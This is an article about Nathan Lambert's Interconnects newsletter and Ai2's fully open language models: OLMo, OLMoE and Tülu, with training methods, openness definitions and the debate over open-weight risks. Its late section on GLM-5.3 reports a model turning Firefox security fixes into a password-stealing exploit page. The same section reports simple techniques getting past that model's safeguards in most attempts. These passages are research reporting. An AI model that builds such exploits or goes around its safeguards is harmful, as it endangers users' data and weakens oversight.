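# Interconnects on Ai2's open language models: OLMo, OLMoE, Tülu and the case for openness

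## Nathan Lambert, Ai2 and the degrees of openness

Interconnects is a newsletter about artificial intelligence that the researcher Nathan Lambert founded and writes. It mainly covers new language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), how they are trained, and open models, which anyone can download and run. From October 2023 until the start of June 2026, Lambert also worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, and helped build many of the models he wrote about. The best known are the OLMo family, spelled Olmo from version 3 onwards.

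A trained language model consists of its weights, billions of numbers adjusted during training. Companies such as Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released open-weight models, publishing the weights but not the training data, and often not the training code. OLMo is a fully open model because Ai2 also publishes the data and code, with enough documentation for outsiders to study or repeat the training. The US National Science Foundation and the chip maker NVIDIA have awarded $152 million for open AI infrastructure of this kind, according to Ai2.

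Lambert began a doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 intending to study microscopic machines, but switched to AI. In May 2022 he joined Hugging Face, the company whose website hosts most open models. After ChatGPT appeared that November, he wrote a post on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The post went viral, and Hugging Face had him form a team. He tells this story in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, where he says he was "just about a nobody" when Ai2 hired him. He began writing the newsletter weekly in 2023. By June 2026 it had more than 70,000 subscribers, about 900 of them paying, by his count in Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026).

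Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, dates the main releases of those years as follows:

- November 2023: Tülu 2, a set of assistant models. Lambert coached Ai2 on how to release them.
- February 2024: OLMo, the first of the fully open family. Lambert did "some basic post-training" and, as he puts it, "squeaked onto the papers".
- September 2024: OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model. For each token (a word or part of a word) it uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters.
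- November 2024: Tülu 3, a training recipe with which Ai2 tried to beat Meta's own assistant models, starting from Meta's Llama 3. Lambert had rounded up the team that summer.
- November 2024: OLMo 2. Its largest version, with 32 billion parameters, followed in March 2025.
- November 2025: Olmo 3, which includes models that reason at length before they answer. Ai2 had hoped to have it out by June or July.

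### From pretraining to post-training

In pretraining, a model predicts the next token at every position in an enormous body of text. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Much of the training text already existed for other reasons. *There is no posttraining data commons* (Hall, 2026) lists Wikipedia, public source code, the question-and-answer sites of Stack Exchange, and Common Crawl, a free archive of the web that now holds about 10 petabytes.

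Post-training turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Lambert divides it into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with good answers. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one judged better by a person or another model. The older approach trains a separate reward model to score answers, while direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly trains the model to make the preferred answer more likely. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, for instance by comparing a number or running code, and correct attempts earn a reward. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) uses "post-training" more loosely, for everything that happens to a model after its first training on the pretraining text. Feuer works on Marin, another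 project that builds fully open models.

Post-training data is harder to make open than pretraining data. Hall points out that pretraining uses documents, whereas post-training uses tasks, and nobody ever built a public stock of tasks. Feuer reports that newer labs get around the shortage by buying closed datasets from brokers. A lab that plans to publish its post-training data can hardly do the same, so it has to write or generate much of the data itself.

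At each stage a developer can publish any of the following, or keep it back:

| | Pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The base model | The finished assistant or reasoning model |
| Data | The filtered documents and the proportions of the mixture | Example answers, preference pairs, tasks with their checkers |
| Code | Programs for filtering and training, with all settings | Training programs for each method, and the graders |
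| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the weights from points along the run | The model after SFT, after preference tuning and after reinforcement learning |
| Logs | Records of errors, crashes and restarts | Rewards and test scores over the run |
| Evaluations | Tests for comparing base models, with the scripts to run them | Tests of chat, mathematics, coding and so on |

Each missing item rules out some kind of research. Researchers need checkpoints to find out when in training a model picked up a skill, and they need the data to check whether it contained a test question. A release of weights can also be incomplete. In the spring of 2025 Lambert, in *Interconnects*, corrected his own review of Qwen 3 to say that Alibaba had not released the base models for the 32-billion-parameter version or the large mixture-of-experts version. He thought the omission had important consequences for research,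 since anyone studying post-training wants to start from a model that has had none. Developers also release odd combinations of these items. Meta published a logbook of the training run for OPT, its open-weight model of 2022, and NVIDIA releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models.

### The koan

In March 2024 one term, "open LLM" (for large language model), covered both Llama and OLMo. Lambert thought this useless, particularly for policymakers, and in Interconnects' *The koan of an open-source LLM* he proposed three classes in place of the simple split between open and closed:

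- *Openly trained models*: the developer publishes data, training code and weights, with no restrictions on use. His examples were OLMo and Pythia, a family of research models from the non-profit EleutherAI.
- *Permissible usage models*: the developer publishes base weights and the code for running them, so that others can adapt and distribute the model. Llama, Mistral and Google's Gemma belong here.
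- *Closed models*: everything else, from GPT-4 to "a random set of fine-tuned weights without much information".

So a model that anyone can download may still count as closed if its maker says too little about it. Licences fit the scheme less well. Llama 2 and Mistral share a class, although Llama 2's licence forbade using its outputs to improve other language models and had a special clause for companies with more than 700 million users, while Mistral used Apache 2.0, a standard licence with almost no restrictions. As a remedy, Lambert proposed letter codes like those of Creative Commons, such as "N.O." for a ban on training with outputs. He left open whether a model still counts as openly trained when access to its dataset is gated.

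Lambert had misused the terms himself. In July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 as an "open-source LLM" without consulting the organizations that look after the term. Lambert admits he "copied their messaging" until Stella Biderman of EleutherAI called him out, and he thinks she was right.

A koan is a Zen Buddhist riddle that logic cannot solve, and the riddle in this case is Meta. Lambert argued that if a definition does not fit what Meta wants, its adoption will slow or stop, because the leading teams have so much cultural influence. The field can't easily do without Meta either, since open models may be unaffordable without rich companies behind them. A strict definition might therefore not change how companies talk, but it is still possible to write one. Seven months later, the Open Source Initiative adopted a definition that Llama 2 does not meet.

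### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, announced version 1.0 of a definition of open-source AI on 28 October 2024. Its board spent much of a public question session the next day answering concerns about the new definition, as Brockmeier (2024) reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*. Under the definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system. Its maker must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information", which means enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This information includes a full description of all the training data and a list of where to get any that is public or for sale. The definition mentions intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what a developer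 might include.

Lambert's top class requires developers to release all the training data. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) requires a description of the data, and its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* adds that developers must share whatever data anyone may legally reshare. The two standards therefore differ over data that can't legally be reshared. A hospital could train a model on patient records, describe them thoroughly, release everything else and call the result open source, though it would not be an openly trained model in Lambert's sense. Kühn (2024), in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, called the adoption of the OSI's definition a moment that advocates of software freedom had feared for decades. Some critics want access to all the data, but the OSI replied that requiring this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

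Lambert disagreed with the critics, though an Ai2 researcher might have been expected to side with them. In *On the current definition of open-source AI*, an Interconnects post about a late draft, he called the data clause a compromise and defended it, arguing that a definition cannot require people to break the law. His example was Dolma, the dataset Ai2 built for OLMo, only part of which was wholly clear of questions about copyright and personal data. A stricter rule could therefore have been a problem for Ai2 too. He said he wrote the piece to make sure that his views and Ai2's strategy were up to date with the coming definition.

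Few well-known models meet either standard. OSI volunteers who tried out the definition found that OLMo, Pythia, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project met it, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral did not. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases and finds none that includes the data recipe the OSI asks for.

The OSI said the volunteers' results were "not certifications of any kind", and it does not review individual systems. So when Ai2 released the largest OLMo 2 in March 2025, a member of the OSI's public forum opened a thread titled *OLMo 2 32B* to discuss whether it qualified. The member thought the model complied and asked whether any required component was missing. Nobody named one, but the main objector attacked Ai2's honesty on two counts.

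One objection was about benchmarks. Ai2 had claimed that OLMo 2 matched or beat Qwen 2.5 32B and Mistral 24B. The objector copied out ten test scores for each model and misread several, but the figures do support the complaint. OLMo 2 beat Mistral's model on two of the ten tests and Qwen's on three, and its average score was lower than either of theirs. Other members replied that neither rival had an open training pipeline, and that Ai2's headline claim was only that OLMo 2 was the first *fully open* model to outperform GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. One of them noted that OLMo 2 topped the European Open Source AI Index, which ranks models by openness.

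The objector also charged that Ai2 markets itself as open source while many of its models are built on Meta's Llama. This applies to Tülu 3 but not to OLMo 2, which Ai2 trained from scratch. Lambert himself had said it was reasonable to deny the open-source label to a model fine-tuned from a non-open one, however open the added data. Yet in the October 2026 Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) lists Tülu 3 as "fully open" alongside OLMo. The label fits the post-training recipe, which Ai2 published, but not the Llama-based models trained with it, because Meta has not released Llama's training data.

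### Builder and commentator

Lambert used "we" when he announced Ai2's models to his readers, often on release day. The koan post, which puts OLMo in the top class, ends, "We released OLMo Instruct! A long way to go, but hey, it's open." In early 2025 he opened an *Interconnects* essay about OpenAI's Deep Research by mentioning an iPhone app for "our OLMoE model". The correction about Qwen 3 came directly after a note that Ai2's new 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 was competitive with Gemma and Llama models of similar size. The 2025 index of *Interconnects* includes an interview with the leaders of OLMo 2, his colleagues, in the same list as reviews of Qwen 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

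Lambert's posts include details that an outside reviewer could not supply. In *Tülu 3*, his release post of November 2024, he wrote that open developers had for too long relied mostly on one preference dataset, UltraFeedback, which has about 60,000 examples. Ai2's effort to scale up such data was among the work he was proudest of. He could also be frank about failures, though sometimes late. When he left Ai2, he wrote that it had been too slow to react to reasoning models, although Tülu 3 had already used similar methods.

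Readers do not get an independent verdict on Ai2 from Lambert, which matters because others treat him as an authority on the whole field. In November 2025, the month Olmo 3 came out, the software developer and blogger Willison (2025) quoted him at length on the standing of Chinese labs. Lambert was generous to them in that passage, and there is little sign that he disparaged rivals. Bias is more likely in his choice of criteria, since a writer who cares most about how much a developer publishes will tend to rank Ai2 at the top.

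People often told Lambert that they would not know of Ai2 without his writing. He wrote in his farewell that such statements are "overblown, but they are partially true". He often thought he got more recognition than he deserved for work that teams had done.

Lambert published that farewell on 2 June 2026. He is now executive director of Trillium Labs, which the Interconnects About page describes as "a non-profit working to build the open science of frontier AI". Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, calls it "my new post-training non-profit". A later line on the About page, which still describes him as training models at Ai2, is out of date.

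On the same page, Lambert discloses that since June 2026 he has been a paid adviser to Mercor, which supplies AI labs with training data and evaluations, and to Arcee AI, an American open-weight model developer that Interconnects had already interviewed at length. He invests only in index funds and takes no advertising. He says he took the advisory work to catch up on how the leading labs approach post-training, and he promises to quit if he ever feels unable to speak his mind. He still has a stake in the subject, though it has changed. In the farewell he judged fully open post-training recipes to be about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further back, and he now runs an organisation that works on that problem.

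## OLMo and OLMoE: openness as a condition of research

Lambert announced the first OLMo models on Interconnects in February 2024 and wrote that this line of work was probably the main reason he had joined Ai2. The release contained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter (7B) model and one 1-billion-parameter (1B) model. Ai2 trained the main 7B model on 2.46 trillion tokens and the 1B model on 2 trillion. The four 7B versions started from the same initial weights and differed in hardware, token count and the last stage of training. Ai2 tested whether its code ran equally well on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and the results were nearly identical.

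In *OLMo*, Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024) say they released the weights with the training and evaluation code, the training logs, more than 500 checkpoints, and tools for working out which text the model was trained on at each step. They acknowledge that the paper doesn't describe the failed training runs in detail.

The text came from Dolma, a dataset of about three trillion tokens that Ai2 had first published in August 2023. Web pages from Common Crawl make up about four fifths of it. The rest is code, Reddit posts, scientific papers, public-domain books and Wikipedia. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dolma* that they followed other developers' practice as far as it was known, so that research on Dolma would also help people understand models trained on secret data. Where they had no known practice to follow, they trained small models on differently filtered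 data, stopped each after 150 billion tokens and compared the scores. In one test, deleting paragraphs that did not end in punctuation worked better on its own than either of two established sets of filtering rules, and combining it with one of those sets worked best.

### Was it one of the best?

Lambert claimed that OLMo 7B was the best downloadable base model of its size or one of the best, depending on the evaluation. He added that it "lags slightly" on tests such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

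The paper supports "one of the best" only among the models it tested. On eight tests of common sense and basic science, OLMo 7B averaged 69.3, fifth of seven models of about its size. Llama 2 7B came first with 70.5, so only 1.2 points separated the top five. The comparison did not include Mistral 7B, a strong rival.

"Slightly" is too generous a description for the base model, which scored 28.3% on MMLU when guessing would give 25%. It is more accurate after supervised fine-tuning, when OLMo reached 47.3%, against 50.4% for Llama 2 with the same Tülu 2 data. Groeneveld and colleagues suggest that the gap remained because Ai2 had designed that data for Llama models and because Llama 2's own training text, as Meta had reported, contained MMLU test questions.

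Ai2 fixed much of the weakness within months. Its April 2024 update, OLMo 1.7-7B, raised the MMLU score by 24 points to 52%. VentureBeat reported that Ai2 had added a second training stage of 50 billion tokens, drawn from Wikipedia, mathematical web pages and Flan, a collection of tasks phrased as instructions. Lambert had heard rumours that Mistral used instruction data at the end of pretraining, and in the launch post he had wondered what effect it would have.

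Lambert also wanted to compare models by performance per training token rather than by raw scores. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so among models of equal size, the one trained on more tokens took more compute and should do better even if its recipe is no better. He therefore didn't compare OLMo much with Mistral 7B, which was rumoured to have been trained on two to four times as many tokens as Llama 2.

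That is a sensible measure for a researcher choosing which recipe to copy, but OLMo does worse on it than Llama 2. Lambert wrote that OLMo "edges out" Llama 2 by training on about 20% more tokens. In the paper's main comparison, however, OLMo scores lower despite the extra tokens, so it is even further behind per token. The measure also depends on developers disclosing their token counts. It matters little to someone who only wants to run the model, since two 7B models cost about the same to run however long they were trained.

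### What researchers can do with known data

Regardless of how it ranked, OLMo could support research that Llama and Mistral could not. In the launch post, Lambert argued that research on pretraining had the most to gain, because people who know the training data can study where a model's behaviour comes from. He also thought the results would last longer, because anyone can return to the same OLMo checkpoint years later, while a finding about ChatGPT may hold only until OpenAI changes the system.

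One use of open training data is checking it for test questions, which a model may answer from memory. With Llama 2, outsiders have to rely on what Meta tells them about such overlap. Soldaini and colleagues published a tool that stores test examples in a compact index and flags training text that matches them. For OLMo, Ai2 removed every document with paragraphs from Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from 585 different domains. The method does not cover code, and Groeneveld and colleagues warn that contamination may partly explain OLMo's unusually good results in that area.

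Lambert's more ambitious example was Books3, a collection of copyrighted books that developers had used to train models such as the original LLaMA. Ai2 left it out of Dolma because of the lawsuits over it. Lambert proposed that researchers could add Books3 to OLMo's known mixture, train again, and publish the change in scores without publishing the model, which would give policymakers an estimate of what the books contribute. The design is sound because only the books would differ between runs. Open data removes the scientific obstacle to this experiment, but researchers would still face legal obstacles to obtaining the disputed books and training on them.

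Access to Dolma was restricted at first. Ai2 released the OLMo code and weights under Apache 2.0 but put the dataset under its own ImpACT licence, as a "medium risk artifact". Users had to accept terms on transparency, risk mitigation and responsible use, according to Maginative's *Allen Institute Unveils Dolma, Largest Open Training Dataset for Large Language Models*. One reader of Lambert's launch post was pleased to have code, data and weights at last, but pointed out that users still had to fill in a form to get Dolma.

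The objection was fair for about eight months, until Ai2 moved Dolma to ODC-BY on 15 April 2024. This standard licence lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the data as long as they credit the source. Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had used Dolma in ways the institute had not expected, such as predicting what data closed models had trained on, and that these uses called for a more flexible licence.

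The most direct test of Lambert's argument came in 2026, with a later model. Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty of Georgia Tech wanted to trace the origins of a model's social reasoning, its ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a single training document affected the model's answer to a question. The technique only makes sense if the model trained on that document, so they chose Olmo 3 and its dataset, Dolma 3, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*.

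Dolma 3 has about 1.26 billion documents, too many to examine individually. Matlin and Chakraborty sampled 5.68 million of them, spread over 576 categories of topic and format, and added up each category's estimated influence on the model's answers to four tests. SocialIQA tests social reasoning, ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science, and two parts of MMLU test knowledge of social science and of technical subjects. The model's SocialIQA answers depended unusually heavily on literature, customer-support exchanges and other writing full of dialogue. The pattern of influence for social science knowledge was much closer to that for technical subjects.

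They then tested the link by making Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category. Its SocialIQA score fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category. This is good evidence that the influence estimates found something real, though unlearning differs from training a new model without those documents, and the causal test covered only one category. The study also traces an ability to kinds of writing, not a particular answer to its source. Even so, outsiders could not run this study on an open-weight model such as Qwen.

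### Inside a mixture-of-experts model

OLMoE, which followed in September 2024, extended this openness to a design that most developers kept to themselves. In an ordinary, or dense, model every token passes through all the parameters of each layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large part of the layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and uses eight at a time. Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024), in *OLMoE*, describe the routing, which works as follows in each layer:

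1. A small learned component, the router, computes a score for each of the 64 experts from the token's current representation.
2. A softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
3. The eight experts with the highest probabilities process the token. The other 56 do no work.
4. The layer multiplies each expert's output by that expert's probability and adds up the eight results.

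The output for an input x is the sum of pᵢ(x)·Eᵢ(x) over the eight chosen experts, where Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and pᵢ(x) is its probability.

OLMoE uses only 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about as much computation as a dense 1B model, but a computer still has to hold all of them in memory.

Routers can also go wrong during training. In one experiment, the first layer sent every token to a single expert, and later to two, leaving the rest unused. To prevent this, Ai2 added a penalty for uneven use of the experts. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the penalty may keep the experts from specialising, because it forces the model to use them all about equally.

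The OLMoE paper compares a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters to a mixture-of-experts model with 1.3 billion active parameters, trained on the same data with otherwise identical settings. The mixture-of-experts model matched the dense model's final performance after about a third of the tokens, but it processed only 23,600 tokens per second on each chip, compared with 37,500 for the dense model. Needing a third of the tokens at 63% of the speed makes training about 1.9 times faster, which the paper rounds to two. The comparison matches the models on computation per token but not on memory, since the mixture-of-experts model has to store five times as many parameters.

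OLMoE's MMLU scores before post-training show where this put it among its rivals:

| Model | Active parameters | Training data published | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B (July 2024) | 1.3 billion | Yes | 32.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.2 billion | No | 38.2 |
| DCLM 1B | 1.4 billion | Yes | 48.5 |
| OLMoE | 1.3 billion | Yes | 54.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.7 billion | No | 46.2 |
| OLMo 7B (July 2024) | 6.9 billion | Yes | 54.9 |
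| Qwen 1.5 mixture-of-experts | 2.7 billion | No | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.0 billion | No | 66.9 |

OLMoE nearly equalled Ai2's own 7B model with under a fifth of the active parameters. This result came partly from better data, because Ai2 had replaced Dolma's web pages with DCLM-Baseline, a more carefully filtered set.

The paper's experiments may have been as useful to other developers as the model. Earlier researchers had reported that "upcycling", or copying a trained dense model's layers to make the first experts, can save a lot of computation. They found that a model trained from scratch needed 120% of the dense model's original training budget to catch up with an upcycled one. In Ai2's test it needed about 25%, so Ai2 trained OLMoE from scratch. The two tests used different kinds of model, and Ai2 published its settings and logs so that others could investigate why the results differed.

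### How laboratories spend their computing power

Lambert's Interconnects post on the release, *OLMoE and the hidden simplicity in training better foundation models*, discusses OLMoE only in its first part and is mostly about how leading laboratories work. He mainly argued that they have no secret trick and improve their models through many small gains. OLMoE came from largely the same team and the same processes as Ai2's earlier, less competitive models. He also allowed for some luck, since the pretrained model may have suited the post-training data, which included a preview of Tülu 3's data.

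According to Lambert, laboratories give roughly 60% of their computing power to pretraining, 25% to post-training, 10% to data and 5% to everything else. These ballpark figures appear to rest largely on what friends at the laboratories told him. Pretraining gets the most computing power but has the fewest researchers, and he described fierce internal fights over the allocation.

He had firmer numbers for why post-training needs so much computing. Training a 7B model on 500,000 examples takes a day or two on one or two machines with eight NVIDIA H100 chips each. Producing the examples takes longer. In Ai2's recent experiments, one such machine generated about one completion per second, so 500,000 completions would take 5.8 days. Developers often generate 10 to 30 completions per prompt and keep only the best. At 30 per prompt, the same machine would need about 174 days, before any filtering.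 A laboratory can finish sooner by dividing the work among many machines, but it still pays for the same total machine time.

Lambert thought smaller organisations should look for a niche. Ai2's niche was to be the most open, which he considered valuable for policy debates but perhaps not "sustainable forever".

### Why build open models at all?

He made the fuller case for that niche in Interconnects' *Why I build open language models*, published on 30 October 2024, his first anniversary at Ai2. He called the OLMo models "research infrastructure more than just standalone artifacts". Much of the job was dull work he called "white rice research", which meant releasing solid models that might not quite beat Meta's and documenting them well enough for other groups to pursue ideas Ai2 had no time for.

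The essay also makes a political argument. Meta then dominated open AI but could stop releasing models at any time, and Lambert thought it released them mainly to weaken its competitors. With a healthier supply of open models, he expected profits to go to product makers instead of the big platforms, organisations to keep control of their data, and regulators to examine systems directly instead of through access that companies arrange.

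Some of these claims overstate what openness can do. Lambert conceded that control "is not democratized", because few organisations can afford to train large models, although everyone can see the decisions. Regulators gain direct access only to openly released models, and the strongest models are usually closed. One commenter, who had worked at Google and Meta, viewed Meta more favourably, arguing that a partly open Llama makes it easier to build a fully open model. In his Harvard lecture two years later, Lambert listed opposition to concentrated power as one reason people support open models, but gave scientific progress as his own.

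### The risks of open weights

In the essay's most contested sentence, Lambert wrote that many of the risks "experts" had expected from open models, including disinformation, biological threats and phishing, "have been disproven", and cited a paper. A reader who had used OLMo checkpoints in research objected that the paper showed only that existing studies were insufficient to prove the risks existed. The reader added that good open models had been around for only a year, and that someone might yet combine a large Llama model with a synthetic voice to run telephone scams.

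The reader was right about the logic, since a lack of evidence after one year does not disprove a risk. Lambert has since used more careful language himself. His *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) recommends a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues as showing that text models "very marginally increased" documented risks.

By then computer security had become the main worry. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a closed model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own, and some commentators feared an open-weight equivalent. Lambert opposed a general ban in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, but accepted that hacking might be a "red line" beyond which releasing weights became "morally grey". He was reassured that open models usually took 6 to 18 months to catch up. In July, Lambert (2026) added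 in *6 months to live for open models* that an American ban would not stop criminals from downloading a model that stayed legal in China.

In August the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) places it at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, so the delay was at the short end of Lambert's range. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code of its security fixes before users receive the update. The model worked out the underlying flaws from those fixes, then built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer and steal saved passwords. The attack cost about $1,000 in computing and succeeded against six recent Firefox releases.

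Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. They also acknowledge that defenders can use GLM-5.3. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* noted that Anthropic was the most conspicuous absentee from an open letter in favour of open weights.

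These results show what an attacker could do, not that attackers have done great harm, but they do make "disproven" look premature. They bear much less on Ai2's practice of publishing data, because GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model and an attacker doesn't need its training text. Lambert's critic said much the same about OLMo in 2024, arguing that once Llama was available, releasing OLMo too made little difference to criminals but helped researchers enormously.

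Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* on 30 October, after a month of serious software vulnerabilities. A few weeks earlier he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had come out as an open-weight model in April. He largely stands by that but says he is "nervous about it". He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. In the Firefox case, someone still has to get people to visit the malicious page. But he expects an expensive and laborious change in how the whole industry maintains its software, and he is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for that.

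## Tülu 2 and Tülu 3: publishing a whole post-training recipe

The instruction data for the first OLMo models came from Tülu, another Ai2 project, which is named after a hybrid camel. Tülu covers only post-training. Ai2 usually starts from one of Meta's Llama models and publishes the data, code and checkpoints for its own work. The recipe is open, but a finished model built on Llama is not fully open because its base is closed.

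*Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2023) describes Tülu 2, released in November 2023. The team, which included Lambert, fine-tuned Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 326,154 examples. About a third came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. The team then trained a second version of each model with direct preference optimization (DPO). Nobody had yet publicly shown that DPO worked on a model as large as 70 billion parameters.

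### How DPO works

The older method uses reinforcement learning to raise the scores that a reward model gives the assistant's answers, with a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to pursue the same goal without a separate reward model:

1. Suppose every answer has a hidden reward r, and a judge prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5.
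2. For any given reward, an exact formula describes the model that best balances reward against the penalty. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The constant β sets the weight of the penalty.
3. Solving this formula for r gives β log(π/π_ref), plus a term that is the same for every answer to the prompt. Here π is the trained model's probability for the answer and π_ref is the starting model's.
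4. The judge's choice depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the shared term cancels.

The resulting loss needs only the two models and a set of answer pairs. For a prompt x with preferred answer y_w and rejected answer y_l, it is

L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

averaged over all pairs. Training makes y_w likelier and y_l less likely, and it pushes hardest on pairs that the model ranks the wrong way round.

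DPO appeared in May 2023, but strong models trained with it came only in the autumn, after developers tried a much lower learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. Tülu 2 used 5 × 10⁻⁷, copied from Hugging Face's Zephyr model. In Interconnects' *RLHF progress*, Lambert gives the usual default as 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 600 times larger. The lower rate probably helped because DPO can always reduce its loss on a fixed set of pairs by pushing the probabilities of the two answers further apart, so large steps soon damage the starting model. Lambert also suspected that something about UltraFeedback, the preference dataset used for both models, made DPO work better.

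The first 70B run succeeded, which Lambert said had never happened to him. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. But the average over seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1, mainly because the score for answering questions in many languages dropped from 53.6 to 35.8. Ivison and colleagues point out that their training data was mostly English.

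The run showed that DPO was stable at this size and produced answers that GPT-4 judged better, but it did not show that DPO made the model more capable. Even the AlpacaEval gain is hard to interpret, because GPT-4 had also rated the answers in UltraFeedback. Interconnects acknowledged at the time that this might be a form of contamination and that it was hard to measure.

### Open recipes surge and fall behind

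Lambert's launch post for *Tülu 3* describes open post-training as alternating between rapid progress and setbacks. In early 2023 open developers moved faster than companies, fine-tuning the first LLaMA on small sets of examples. They then fell behind because many doubted they needed human feedback data, and few could afford the $100,000 to $1 million it cost. They recovered with DPO, and Christopher Manning, one of its inventors, thanked Lambert for "saving DPO".

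Another slump followed. In 2024, Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* described the field as largely unchanged since the DPO models of the previous autumn. Meanwhile, Meta's report on Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's on Nemotron suggested that companies were running much larger, multi-stage post-training programmes.

Ai2's target was Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct. Lambert estimated that Meta's post-training team had about 200 people, while the Tülu 3 paper has about twenty authors. He later said this difference was a big reason Ai2 used a simpler design, with three consecutive training stages instead of the six rounds of post-training Meta ran on Llama 3.

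### The Tülu 3 recipe

Ai2 began by choosing its tests. It used twelve scores to guide development and did not look at the results of seven other tests until the models were finished. It then searched its training prompts for test questions. According to the technical paper, also titled *Tülu 3*, a test question overlaps with a training prompt if more than half of its tokens belong to eight-token sequences that also occur in that prompt. If a dataset overlapped with more than 2% of any test, Ai2 removed either the matching examples or the whole dataset. This removed 11.3% of one popular set of math problems.

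The final mixture for supervised fine-tuning had 939,344 prompts. To fill gaps, Ai2 had GPT-4o write problems from the viewpoint of about 250,000 invented personas, such as a machine learning researcher, so that the problems would vary. Without this data in training, the 8B model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Ai2 dropped the ShareGPT conversations because the users who posted them had never agreed to their use for training.

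To build the preference data, Ai2 collected answers to each prompt from four models and had GPT-4o rate them from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and Ai2 picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. For some prompts, one answer in the pair came from the Tülu model after supervised fine-tuning. Adding this "on-policy" data, which gives the model feedback on its own answers, improved results.

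With this method Ai2 built 334,302 pairs for the 70B model and 271,409 for the 8B model, far more than UltraFeedback's 60,000 examples. New prompts mattered more than the number of pairs. When Ai2 grew UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining answers to the same prompts, average performance hardly changed.

This part of the recipe uses ratings from GPT-4o, a closed model, but an open-weight model worked about as well. In a test on 10,000 prompts, models trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3, and models trained on ratings from Llama 3.1 405B averaged 57.2. Ai2 chose GPT-4o because it was cheaper and easier to use.

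For DPO, Ai2 used a variant that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length, which counters the tendency to favour long answers. In early trials, only this version beat the model it started from. Reinforcement learning with a reward model came close to DPO's average score, but took 28 hours on two machines instead of four hours on one.

**Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).** The last stage used about 30,000 prompts, half of them math problems and half instructions such as a required number of paragraphs. The training program tries to maximise

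E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where v(x, y) is a constant α if the answer y to prompt x is correct and 0 otherwise. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. Ai2 set α to 10.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prompt asks for the price of seven 8-dollar tickets after a 6-dollar discount, and the model samples four answers, 50, 50, 56 and 62. The two correct answers each get a reward of 10 and the others get 0, so the average reward is 5. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses a second network to predict the reward. If that network predicts 5, PPO makes the correct answers more likely because their reward was 5 above the prediction, and the wrong ones less likely because theirs was 5 below.

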